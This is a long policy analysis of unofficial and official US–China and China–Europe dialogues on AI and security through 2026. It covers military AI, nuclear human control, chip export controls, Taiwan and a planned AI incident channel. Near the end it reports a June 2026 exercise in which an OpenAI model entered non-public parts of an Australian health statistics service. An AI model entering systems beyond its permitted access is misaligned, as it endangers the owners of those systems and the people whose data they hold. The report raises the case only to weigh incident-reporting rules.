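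Sisson admits that nobody has an accepted way to estimate the probabilities, although multiplying probability by harm looks like the most rigorous method. In an invented example, one kind of failure would kill 1,000 people, and experts put its yearly probability anywhere between 0.1% and 5%, so its expected toll is between 1 and 50 deaths a year. Another would kill 100 people and has a known yearly probability of 10%, so its expected toll is 10 deaths a year. Either failure could rank first, depending on which expert the governments believe. Sun Chenghao of CISS would therefore begin with systems that are nearly ready for use and keep watching the less mature ones in case they develop suddenly.

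Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, explains why rules on military AI are so hard to check. Software that can attack a network may sit on civilian computers as well as military ones. Within an army, a drone that uses AI looks much like a drone that doesn't. If a government opened its systems far enough to prove the difference, it might also expose their weaknesses. Most of the measures he suggests therefore need little or no inspection:

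- Each side would tell the other about peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems.
- In routine encounters, such as when one side's jets intercept the other's, a person would have to authorise any use of weapons.
- Neither side would use AI to fake official messages between the two governments.
- Neither would use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command systems.

Sun also wants advance notice, along with reports after operations and joint crisis simulations. The two teams could turn their shared interest in advance notice into a joint proposal, but they would first have to agree on what armies should announce. Kahl would have them announce exercises, while Sun would have them announce deployments, which armies are usually much less willing to reveal.

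Sun also sees a problem with the phrase "human control", because in many systems the person supposedly in control only approves what the machine recommends and has little chance to intervene. He argues that governments should be able to demonstrate that the control is genuine. This goes well beyond the 2020 wording, which an army could satisfy by putting an officer in front of a screen, whether or not that officer exercised any real control.

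Xiao's contribution is the most revealing about agendas. Sisson had asked which military dangers to tackle first, and Xiao largely explained why the two countries distrust each other. Her examples included American export controls, investment screening and the blacklisting of Chinese companies, which she said China sees as an effort to contain it. She brought chip controls into a discussion about weapons because she thought they explained why progress on weapons was so slow. She would begin with less sensitive matters, such as safety principles.

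### How the participants managed to talk about war

Before the early rounds, the teams exchanged memos about how AI systems fail. Meserole considered the memos among the most useful things the teams did. If American officers believe that Chinese officers don't understand the technology's faults, they may expect China to deploy it recklessly and feel pressure to cut corners themselves. A well-informed memo from the Chinese side gives them less reason to expect this.

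Scenarios also helped. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, never said which country had caused the accident in a scenario, so neither team had to defend its own armed forces. Even the first attempt included nuclear weapons, and Schneider was surprised that the teams could discuss them. Later the organisers put Americans and Chinese on the same teams. The two sides took turns writing the scenarios, and each learned something about the other's fears from the scenarios the other chose.

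Leaving the countries in a scenario unnamed makes the conversation easier, but it removes much of what would make a real crisis dangerous. Two officers may agree on how to handle a malfunctioning drone near an unnamed island but disagree completely if the island is Taiwan.

The participants acknowledged other limits. Xiao said new sanctions made the meetings harder. Schneider pointed out that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the teams were still waiting for comparable Chinese documents. When a journalist asked how the two countries' military approaches differed, nobody answered at first. Schneider then said no one on the panel could speak for either military. The Chinese team does include two retired senior colonels, and CISS says a few other important members prefer not to be named.

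### The talks between China and Europe

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue also chose military AI from the start. According to CISS (2023), the Centre's representatives proposed the subject at a preparatory meeting in October 2023. Scholars, technology companies and international organisations took part in the four rounds that followed. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) describes the results.

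In the maritime scenario, an AI system that advises commanders mistakes a civilian ship for a threat. Participants blamed poor training data, automated decisions and the lack of any standard way for agencies and countries to contact each other after such an incident. The land scenario was about who is responsible when an AI weapon does something nobody intended. The fault could lie with its designers, its operators or the officials who approved its use.

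The participants consistently agreed only that the risks were urgent and that dialogue should continue. They also favoured building confidence gradually, starting with technical faults such as bias and unreliability. They recommended slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages to leave time for human judgement. This is bolder than it sounds, because speed is one of the main reasons armies want AI.

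The summary does not mention off-limits targets or nuclear decisions, which were prominent in the American dialogue. It focuses more on private companies, whose growing role may weaken governments' control over the technology. The difference makes sense because American and Chinese forces meet regularly in the western Pacific, and each government plans for a war with the other. Europeans and Chinese have less to fear from each other's weapons, which probably makes their talks calmer and gives them less to settle. The summary recommends that defence and foreign policy officials attend future meetings as observers, which would turn a Track II dialogue into a Track 1.5 one.

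### From weapons to terrorists

By February 2026 both of CISS's dialogues had moved towards the misuse of AI by non-state actors. CISS's *5th Round of "China-Europe Dialogue on AI and International Security"* (2026) reports that this was the subject of the next China–Europe round. It was also the subject of a new set of essays from the American dialogue, Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. In the essays, Kyle Chan proposes common guidelines so that terrorists cannot simply look for whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards.

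The teams may have changed subject because AI had become more useful to terrorists. They may also have run out of useful things to say about weapons. Either way, the hard subjects still came up. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings doubted that Chan's measures would be enough while the great powers were arming against each other. He ended his essay by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence, confederation or commonwealth that both could accept.

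More surprisingly, Sun supports a kind of export control. In the Chinese report on non-state misuse by Lu, Xiao and colleagues, he recommends that countries bring powerful models and key equipment under multilateral export controls to keep them from terrorists. He says the best-known existing rules mostly serve technological competition, but concedes that they may also stop unidentified users from obtaining advanced models. He also suggests that cloud companies could borrow from an American programme for vetting foreign buyers. Sun is not endorsing American restrictions on China, but a Chinese expert can evidently discuss export controls constructively when they are aimed at a common enemy. Organisers who keep export controls off every agenda will miss the chance for such discussions.

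Disinformation has received less attention. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Dong Ting writes that it has barely entered US–China talks on AI, even as the talks have taken up more subjects, and that it usually comes up as an accusation. Schneider's scenarios, however, did include it. Dong suggests starting with an arrangement that gives both governments a few hours to check a suspicious video before they respond.

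### A consensus text on chips

The digital economy dialogue, which met in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025, is the clearest exception to the rule against discussing chips. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, led an American group of eight. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the country's semiconductor industry association, the dean of Peking University's School of Integrated Circuits, and Xiao.

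The delegates agreed that export controls and tariffs had hurt both economies, and that a complete separation would be "unbearable". They expected the United States to keep restricting advanced AI chips but to allow some exports below the leading edge. This was a safe forecast, because the finished text already mentions an American tax on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. They also agreed that the restrictions had at first held back Chinese AI models, and that Chinese companies had responded by developing their own chips.

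In recommendations published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the delegates said both governments should move from broad restrictions on chips towards "assessments and permits for chips for uses that do not have national security implications". They proposed a joint technical body to clarify which exports need a licence for security reasons and set up a process for taking companies and technologies off the control lists. They proposed a similar but separate system for rare earths, the minerals whose export China had restricted in response to the chip controls. They also suggested that governments consider technology for tracing supply chains, to speed up customs and reduce the cost of compliance. The tracing records could also help inspectors verify an AI agreement.

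On AI, the delegates recommended that:

- neither country should carry out cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure
- the governments should begin talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on testing methods that work together
- leading laboratories and safety experts should hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control, free from "bilateral pressures"
- both countries should promote safety red lines through the United Nations and elsewhere, and invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks
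- researchers should work together on AI for health care, biotechnology and green technology

The participants who discussed chips also agreed on loss of control and testing. This counts against the view that mentioning export controls will prevent agreement on everything else on the agenda. But it is only one case, and the conditions were unusually good. The dialogue was in its eighth round, and on the round's last day Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to delay several trade measures. Failed dialogues also tend not to publish anything, so there may have been others in which discussing chips did prevent agreement.

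The Americans were also unrepresentative of Washington. They came from investment, insurance, consulting, universities and trade groups, and none worked for a chip company or an AI laboratory. Many people in those fields would like trade with China to be easier. The text calls on Washington to ease its chip controls, issue more visas to Chinese scholars and welcome Chinese battery and robotics projects. Beijing would gladly accept much of this. An American delegation of former export control officials would probably have refused to sign it.

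The delegates also did not test whether concessions on chips could secure agreement on something else. They put semiconductors and AI in separate chapters, and neither side offered to trade a concession on one for a concession on the other. Their recommendations do not include verification, which might be worth such a trade.

### Taiwan and technology before a summit

On 11 May 2026, the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a New York non-profit, brought together American and Chinese experts shortly before President Trump travelled to Beijing. Thornton and Sparkman (2026) wrote up the meeting in *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization*, which they say contains their own notes and observations and is not a consensus document.

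Participants widely agreed that Taiwan was the most dangerous flashpoint between the two countries, though they didn't expect a direct confrontation soon. They agreed on little else about Taiwan. The Chinese participants strongly objected to American arms sales and defended Beijing's actions as a way to deter independence, while the Americans replied that China's military pressure could start a cycle of escalation. Each side roughly repeated its government's public position, but they could at least discuss crisis communication, which many of them wanted to expand.

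The two sides were similarly divided on AI. Americans steered the conversation towards leadership in AI and national security, while the Chinese worried more about containment and being shut out of new international rules. Both sides disliked talk of an "AI race" because it encourages recklessness. Some participants thought that China's need for advanced chips and America's need for critical minerals would restrain both governments. Others thought this deterrent had weakened. Thornton and Sparkman recommend more openness about export controls and a clear line between real security concerns and commercial competition.

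They also write that the summit reflected what the participants had advocated. That may be true, but a meeting held so soon before a summit is unlikely to have changed its outcome.

### Whether hard subjects need a room of their own

The four cases differ in ways that matter to an organiser.

| Dialogue | Participants | Closeness to AI safety | Most specific shared position | Visible effect on policy |
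|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–CISS | Security experts, former officials, retired officers | Close: accidents, human control, later misuse | People make the final decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders affirmed the same principle in 2024 |
| China–Europe | Scholars, companies, international organisations | Close: unreliable systems and human judgement | Slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages | None so far |
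| Digital economy | Former officials, business people, academics | Mixed: trade and chips, but also testing and loss of control | No cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres | Governments agreed to AI talks in 2026, as many others had also urged |
| American Foreign Policy committee | Mostly foreign policy and regional specialists | Distant, apart from a general discussion of AI | No agreed text | None that can be separated from the summit |

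Xiao took part in all four. She has discussed weapons in one meeting, chips in another and Taiwan in a third, so safety talks can't be leaving these subjects out simply because Chinese experts refuse to discuss them. The purpose of the meeting and the other people present seem to matter more. When organisers announce a dialogue about military AI, everyone who accepts has already agreed to discuss it. If someone raises the same subject halfway through a meeting about pathogens, it looks like a condition or an attempt to catch the other side off guard.

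The digital economy delegates apparently took the same view. After discussing chips and AI side by side, they asked governments to protect talks on loss of control from other disputes, and they considered moving AI into a separate dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander want a similar separation in the official talks.

The subjects have still overlapped, however, even when discussed in separate meetings. Xiao raised export controls in the papers on weapons, and O'Hanlon raised Taiwan in the essays on terrorism. An organiser might also reasonably ask experts such as Xiao, who attend several of these meetings, to look for places where a concession on one subject could be traded for a concession on another.

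### Agreement that binds no one

A sceptic would say that the participants agreed only because the wording was too vague to require them to give anything up. One way to test this is to ask what either government would have to stop doing if it adopted the text.

The 2020 points on weapons would require very little of either government. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The dialogue's phrase about appropriate human oversight requires nothing more, and each army can decide for itself what is appropriate. The recommendation on chips has the same weakness. Both governments could accept permits for chips with no security implications, and Washington could then say that every advanced AI chip has them. The two countries disagree about where to draw that line.

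The governments' behaviour also supports the sceptic. Both have declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI (Geopolitechs, *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*), even though their experts had long agreed on similar principles. In 2026, after 14 rounds of the Brookings–CISS dialogue, Sun advised the governments to build on the principles they already share rather than rush into substantive military talks. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

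The nuclear principle is the best evidence on the other side. It is narrow, it rules something out, and the teams agreed on it before the presidents did. Kahl said that the dialogue's members were proud of the leaders' endorsement, but he didn't claim to have caused it, and neither government seems to have wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons anyway. The proposal to put AI data centres off limits would demand more, because it would forbid attacks that military planners on both sides have presumably considered. But the people who signed it have no authority over hackers and suggested no way to detect violations.

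Proposals can therefore be specific, but the specific ones tend to come from individuals, as Kahl's list did, or from delegates with little responsibility for security. The insiders' joint texts are more cautious, probably because officials would take them more seriously.

The two sides can do some specific work without either having to accept a limit. Qi Haotian of Peking University, a member of the CISS team, has sketched what the two governments should tell each other in the first hours of an AI incident. Each would give the time, the sector affected, how confident it was about who was responsible, any signs of a fake, and what it had done to contain the problem. They would leave blame for later. Xiao and colleagues published this as Qi's own suggestion, but two unofficial teams could test such a form in a scenario and fix its faults before any official had to fill it in.

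## Official talks from 2024 to 2026 as a test

An organiser of unofficial talks can leave chip controls off the programme and expect the guests to accept this. Government talks have no neutral organiser, so either delegation can raise a subject even if the other refuses to negotiate about it. The official meetings since 2024 therefore show what happens to an excluded subject when a government cares about it.

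### Geneva, May 2024

The Geneva talks followed from a promise Presidents Biden and Xi made at their summit in November 2023. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. American officials told reporters beforehand that they wanted to talk about risk and would not negotiate over US technology restrictions.

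China brought up the restrictions anyway. Its foreign ministry reported that the delegation had protested against American efforts to hold back Chinese AI. The White House reported that its own delegation had raised the misuse of AI, "including by" China. The two sides issued no joint statement. That August they talked about holding a second round at a suitable time, but they had not held one by the time Biden left office in January 2025.

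In Geneva, the Americans raised the misuse of AI and included China among those misusing it, so each delegation arrived with a complaint about the other. Organisers recommend a similar-sounding subject, misuse by terrorists.

Americans have since blamed a mismatch between the delegations, saying that the United States sent people who knew about AI while China sent diplomats who specialised in handling the United States. This is partly right, although China's science and planning agencies also sent officials. Others blame mismatched agendas, and the two governments' own summaries support that explanation. The delegations probably differed partly because the agendas did, since a government that sees a meeting as a chance to contest American policy will naturally put its specialists on the United States in charge.

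Poor preparation could explain both problems. A few planning meetings might have revealed that one side wanted to compare risks and the other wanted to discuss restrictions, and might also have produced a better date. Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, semiconductors and other goods on the day of the talks, a week after his administration had revoked some licences to sell chips to the Chinese company Huawei. Even a well-chosen Chinese delegation would have found it hard not to raise these measures.

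Preparation could have given China ten minutes to state its objection to the restrictions before the delegations moved on, even though it would not have settled the disagreement. The Americans had ruled out negotiating about chips, but hearing the objection would not have required that, and it isn't clear that anyone planned for it.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments reported the agreement in their accounts of the meeting.

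The Lima statement was not a treaty, and it contained no inspections, no definition of control and no penalty for breaking it. It covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which was less than the United States had already promised on its own. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy had committed the country to keep a human involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" about nuclear use.

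The most important word missing from the Lima principle is "informing". Suppose an AI system wrongly reports that 200 missiles are on their way and recommends an immediate response, and a president with ten minutes to decide accepts the recommendation. This would not break the Lima principle because a human made the decision, even though the AI system supplied nearly all the reasons for it.

In September 2024, China did not endorse a plan for responsible military AI whose wording was closer to the American version. About 60 countries endorsed the plan at a conference in Seoul, and it called for human involvement in informing and carrying out nuclear decisions. China may have agreed two months later because the wording was narrower, although it may also have preferred to make such a promise directly to the United States than sign a text that other countries had drafted.

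The agreement was possible mainly because it required little of either leader. Neither wanted to hand the decision to a machine, so they had nothing to cancel. They also didn't have to reveal how their countries' command systems worked, as verification would have required. The statement also gave both leaders something to announce at their last meeting before Biden left office.

The pledge is still evidence against a rule that military subjects must stay off the agenda. Newspapers had expected a similar pledge at the 2023 summit, but the leaders did not make one, so agreement took some work even on a point that both accepted. The subject suited the occasion because someone had reduced it to one sentence. An agenda item called "military AI" would have brought in drones, targeting and command software, on which the two armies have much more to lose.

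### From Beijing to New York in 2026

During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to launch new talks on AI safety, Chow reported. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks were meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That aim avoided the mistake made in Geneva, because the people under suspicion belonged to neither government.

Both governments had other concerns. Analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing wanted to prevent new export controls and to have Washington restrain Taiwan. According to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals*, the White House's list of results left out Taiwan, although the island had reportedly featured prominently in the private talks. Export controls and Taiwan, the two subjects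 that organisers most often exclude, were therefore among those that mattered most to China at the meeting that revived the AI talks.

Disputes also arose in the summer over access to Anthropic's Mythos model and over whether Chinese developers had copied American models. Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions for such copying. A company can copy a better model without stealing its weights by training its own model on the better model's answers, a technique called *distillation*.

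These disputes make even a technical agenda harder to manage. Testing a rival's model thoroughly means asking it thousands of difficult questions, and a developer that fears copying won't want a rival to collect the answers. Two governments can avoid this problem by comparing methods and testing only their own models, but the disputes give American companies a new reason to be wary of closer cooperation.

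By September the list of subjects had grown. Asia Times (2026) expected frontier AI risks and intellectual property protection to lead the agenda when Xi came to Washington. Chinese state media and commentators said Trump wanted the AI talks because Washington feared it was losing the race. They also predicted tighter American controls, which came within two months.

The first AI dialogue of Trump's second term took place in New York shortly before that visit. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, and CCTV News reported that it was part of the two countries' eighth round of trade consultations. The two sides were better matched than in Geneva because each sent a senior official who handled economic relations with the other, and the two men already knew each other from the trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry gave no details of the AI discussion and promised only to stay in close contact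 on follow-up work, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

### What the September agreement contains

In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) recounted that American officials announced plans for an AI incident line before Trump and Xi met in Washington. Under the formal agreement, which came out just after the summit, the governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

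ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which nearly match. The obvious difference is the forum's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China called it the AI Dialogue. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. In that sense, the American text could exclude an ordinary model that helped someone break into a bank, which the Chinese text would include. The two governments probably mean the same thing, but the people who run the incident channel shouldn't have to guess whether such a case is covered.

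The two accounts differ less on timing. The Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said it would take place in November. Under both wordings, the New York meeting counts as the first exchange.

Two days after the announcement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was asked whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that he said the United Nations should remain the main channel. China wants the talks with Washington but doesn't want the two countries to appear to be writing the rules for everyone else. Its partners in the developing world would presumably object to that.

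At the September summit, the two sides handled military matters separately from the AI dialogue, agreeing to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The separation lets each group of officials work on what it knows. But if an AI system on a warship fires by mistake, officials must decide whether to treat it as an AI incident or a military one before they know which line to use.

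### Whether the November round took place

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the coming summit in Shenzhen to advance the new dialogue, with the two sides exchanging good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. His emphasis had shifted from the subjects he named in May. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that China's public summary was much vaguer and listed none of these items. The governments had still not announced a date for the next exchange.

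Trump and Xi met two days later for about an hour. By early December, neither government appears to have reported a separate AI session in November. They may have counted the summit as the next exchange, as Bessent's remarks would allow. Officials may also have met without saying so, or the round may have been delayed. The trade talks were easier to follow. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that its agriculture working group would meet soon.

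Trump told NBC that the leaders had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

Bessent reported a more specific result, but he worded it in several ways in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. The first version would forbid a ship's defences from shooting down a missile automatically, while the last would allow an officer to approve an operation in the morning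 and leave the machines to choose targets all day.

Any of the three goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But this account comes from Bessent, and Beijing may describe the agreement differently. Much would also depend on how "major" is defined. Members of the Brookings–CISS dialogue have worked on that question for years, so officials who want to turn the principle into a usable text could start with their definitions.

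### How export controls came back

The United States had kept export controls off the agenda in Geneva. In 2026 it held the first AI dialogue inside the trade talks, where officials were already discussing export controls. The agenda in New York included extending the arrangement the two countries had negotiated in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025. Under that arrangement, the United States suspended a rule that applied its blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on it, and China suspended new curbs on rare earths. At the September summit, the leaders extended the arrangement until 10 January 2027.

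Neither government has said that He and Bessent discussed advanced AI chips during the AI dialogue, and they may not have. The trade setting still matters because they were responsible for both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, and could have considered a bargain linking the two.

But Bessent might not have been able to deliver his half of a bargain. The Commerce Department controls chip exports, and he had publicly disagreed with Howard Lutnick, who runs it. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the department tightened the restrictions again. The new rules also covered chips that Chinese customers rent remotely in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that remote access "has been curtailed".

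The timing was about as bad as it had been in Geneva, but this time the meeting went ahead, and Xi was warm in public. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he says that relations have been generally stable and positive, and asks both sides to address each other's concerns on trade. This is some evidence that a government can keep talking about AI while it disputes chip controls. But unlike his diplomats in Geneva, Xi had good reasons to avoid a quarrel, because he was hosting a large regional summit and had a trade truce to protect.

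Chips may also be worth less as a concession than they used to be. Bessent said that the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence, had attracted few Chinese orders because the country was building up its own suppliers. He has an interest in saying that the controls do little damage to trade. If he is right, offering more H200s would gain Washington very little. The invented bargain assumes that chip relief is worth 4 to China. If it were worth less than 1, China would refuse the package with verification. Newer chips would presumably be more attractive, but Washington would be more reluctant to allow their sale.

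### What Taiwan does to other talks

China's response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan is the clearest case of a dispute ending talks on other subjects. On 5 August 2022, its foreign ministry cancelled three military contacts and suspended five kinds of civilian cooperation. Some took two years to resume.

| Contact | China's action in 2022 | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | Suspended | Formal talks in July 2023 |
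| Defence policy talks | Cancelled | January 2024 |
| Cooperation against illegal drugs | Suspended | New working group in January 2024 |
| Maritime safety talks | Cancelled | April 2024 |
| Calls between theatre commanders | Cancelled | September 2024 |

Most of these subjects had nothing to do with Taiwan. Climate change is also close to an ideal topic by the standards of someone organising AI talks, since it threatens both countries and neither can deal with it alone. China suspended the climate talks partly because Americans valued them. When one side badly wants a dialogue, the other can use it as leverage by withholding it, and this could happen with AI talks too.

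The list also weakens the proposal to protect AI talks by putting civilian agencies in charge, because five of the eight contacts on it were civilian. Trade talks were not on the list, perhaps because stopping them would have hurt China too. If so, the AI dialogue may be safer as part of the trade talks than on its own, even though the subjects fit together awkwardly.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in July 2024, when China announced that it would hold off on a second round of arms control talks with the United States because Washington kept selling weapons to Taiwan. The first round, in November 2023, had been the two countries' first arms control talks in almost five years. In June 2024 Washington had approved the sale of about $360 million worth of attack drones to Taiwan. The officials had not been negotiating about Taiwan, and changing their agenda would not have stopped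 the sale.

Yet Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement only four months later. A suspension stops the regular meetings at which officials work out details, but leaders can still agree on a sentence when they meet. This may help explain why the statement included so little detail, since the officials who might have discussed what human control meant in practice were not holding arms control talks at the time.

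A delay in US arms sales to Taiwan may have helped the AI talks in 2026. Trump had called the sales "a very good negotiating chip", and a package worth more than $14 billion was still under White House review when the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, wrote about it in early September. Heritage expected China to seek further delay. Nobody has shown that the delay was a condition for the AI dialogue. But if Trump approves the package, the 2024 case suggests that China could respond by suspending talks on another subject, and the AI dialogue is one of the newer talks it could suspend.

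Putting Taiwan on the AI agenda wouldn't remove this danger, but officials could at least settle whether the incident channel will stay open if they suspend everything else.

### A telephone that nobody answered

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States for several days. The United States said the balloon was spying, and China said it was a civilian airship blown off course. Right after the shootdown, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

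The equipment worked and the two ministers had used such calls before. China declined the call because it treats contact between senior military officers partly as a sign of how relations are going, while Americans want it most when relations are bad. Diplomats were more successful at staying in contact. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing over the balloon but met China's top diplomat in Munich two weeks after the US shot it down.

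The balloon was slow and visible, so the refusal did little harm. An AI incident could be over in minutes, and it might not be clear at first whose system was responsible. The new channel therefore needs rules that hold even when relations between the two governments are bad. The public statements leave out who will staff it, what counts as an incident, and what the other side should do after a warning. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

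A real case shows how hard the criteria will be to write. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Washington could have kept quiet about this if the two governments had to report only serious damage. Under a rule that covered any model entering a system without permission, Beijing would have received a warning early enough to check its own networks, but it would also have learned something about what an American model could do.

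The second rule is safer but reveals more. A compromise would be to report the kind of system affected and the technical signs of an intrusion, but not the model's capabilities or the details of the test. Officials could rehearse this with harmless invented incidents. Kelly and his co-authors make a similar point about the habit of talking in the title of their paper, and the balloon incident supports it. Regular test messages would at least show whether anyone answers.

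### Which costs come from exclusion

Some of the predicted problems with a narrow agenda did appear, but it is harder to show that the narrow agenda caused them. The best evidence comes from the Geneva talks. The Americans refused to negotiate over restrictions, and the Chinese used the meeting to complain about them, as one might expect if they saw talk of safety as part of an effort to contain China. But China also had tariffs and revoked licences to complain about that month. Putting chips on the agenda without offering any concessions would have done little to reassure China.

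The agreements have also been small. Nothing either government has published about the September dialogue would require it to stop doing anything. This could be because the two sides had no concessions to trade, but it could also be because Trump dislikes regulation. In the invented bargain, an administration that valued verification at 1 instead of 4 would refuse to give chip relief in exchange for it, however broad the agenda. No official meeting so far has tested whether such a trade would work, because no American government has offered one.

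Disputes over Taiwan did the most visible damage, but leaving Taiwan off the agenda explains very little of it. The climate and arms control talks would have been just as exposed if their agendas had included the island, because the two sides had no agreement on how to keep talking during a dispute about it. An excluded subject didn't cause the unanswered call in 2023 either, since the Americans wanted to discuss the balloon.

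Some evidence also supports the organisers' choice. Leaders who disagreed about chips still agreed on nuclear decisions in 2024 and on an incident channel in 2026. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that starting with something easy could build trust. The governments appear to be following that advice. By late November, a trade board had held its first meeting, but nobody had publicly defined what counted as an incident for the AI channel.
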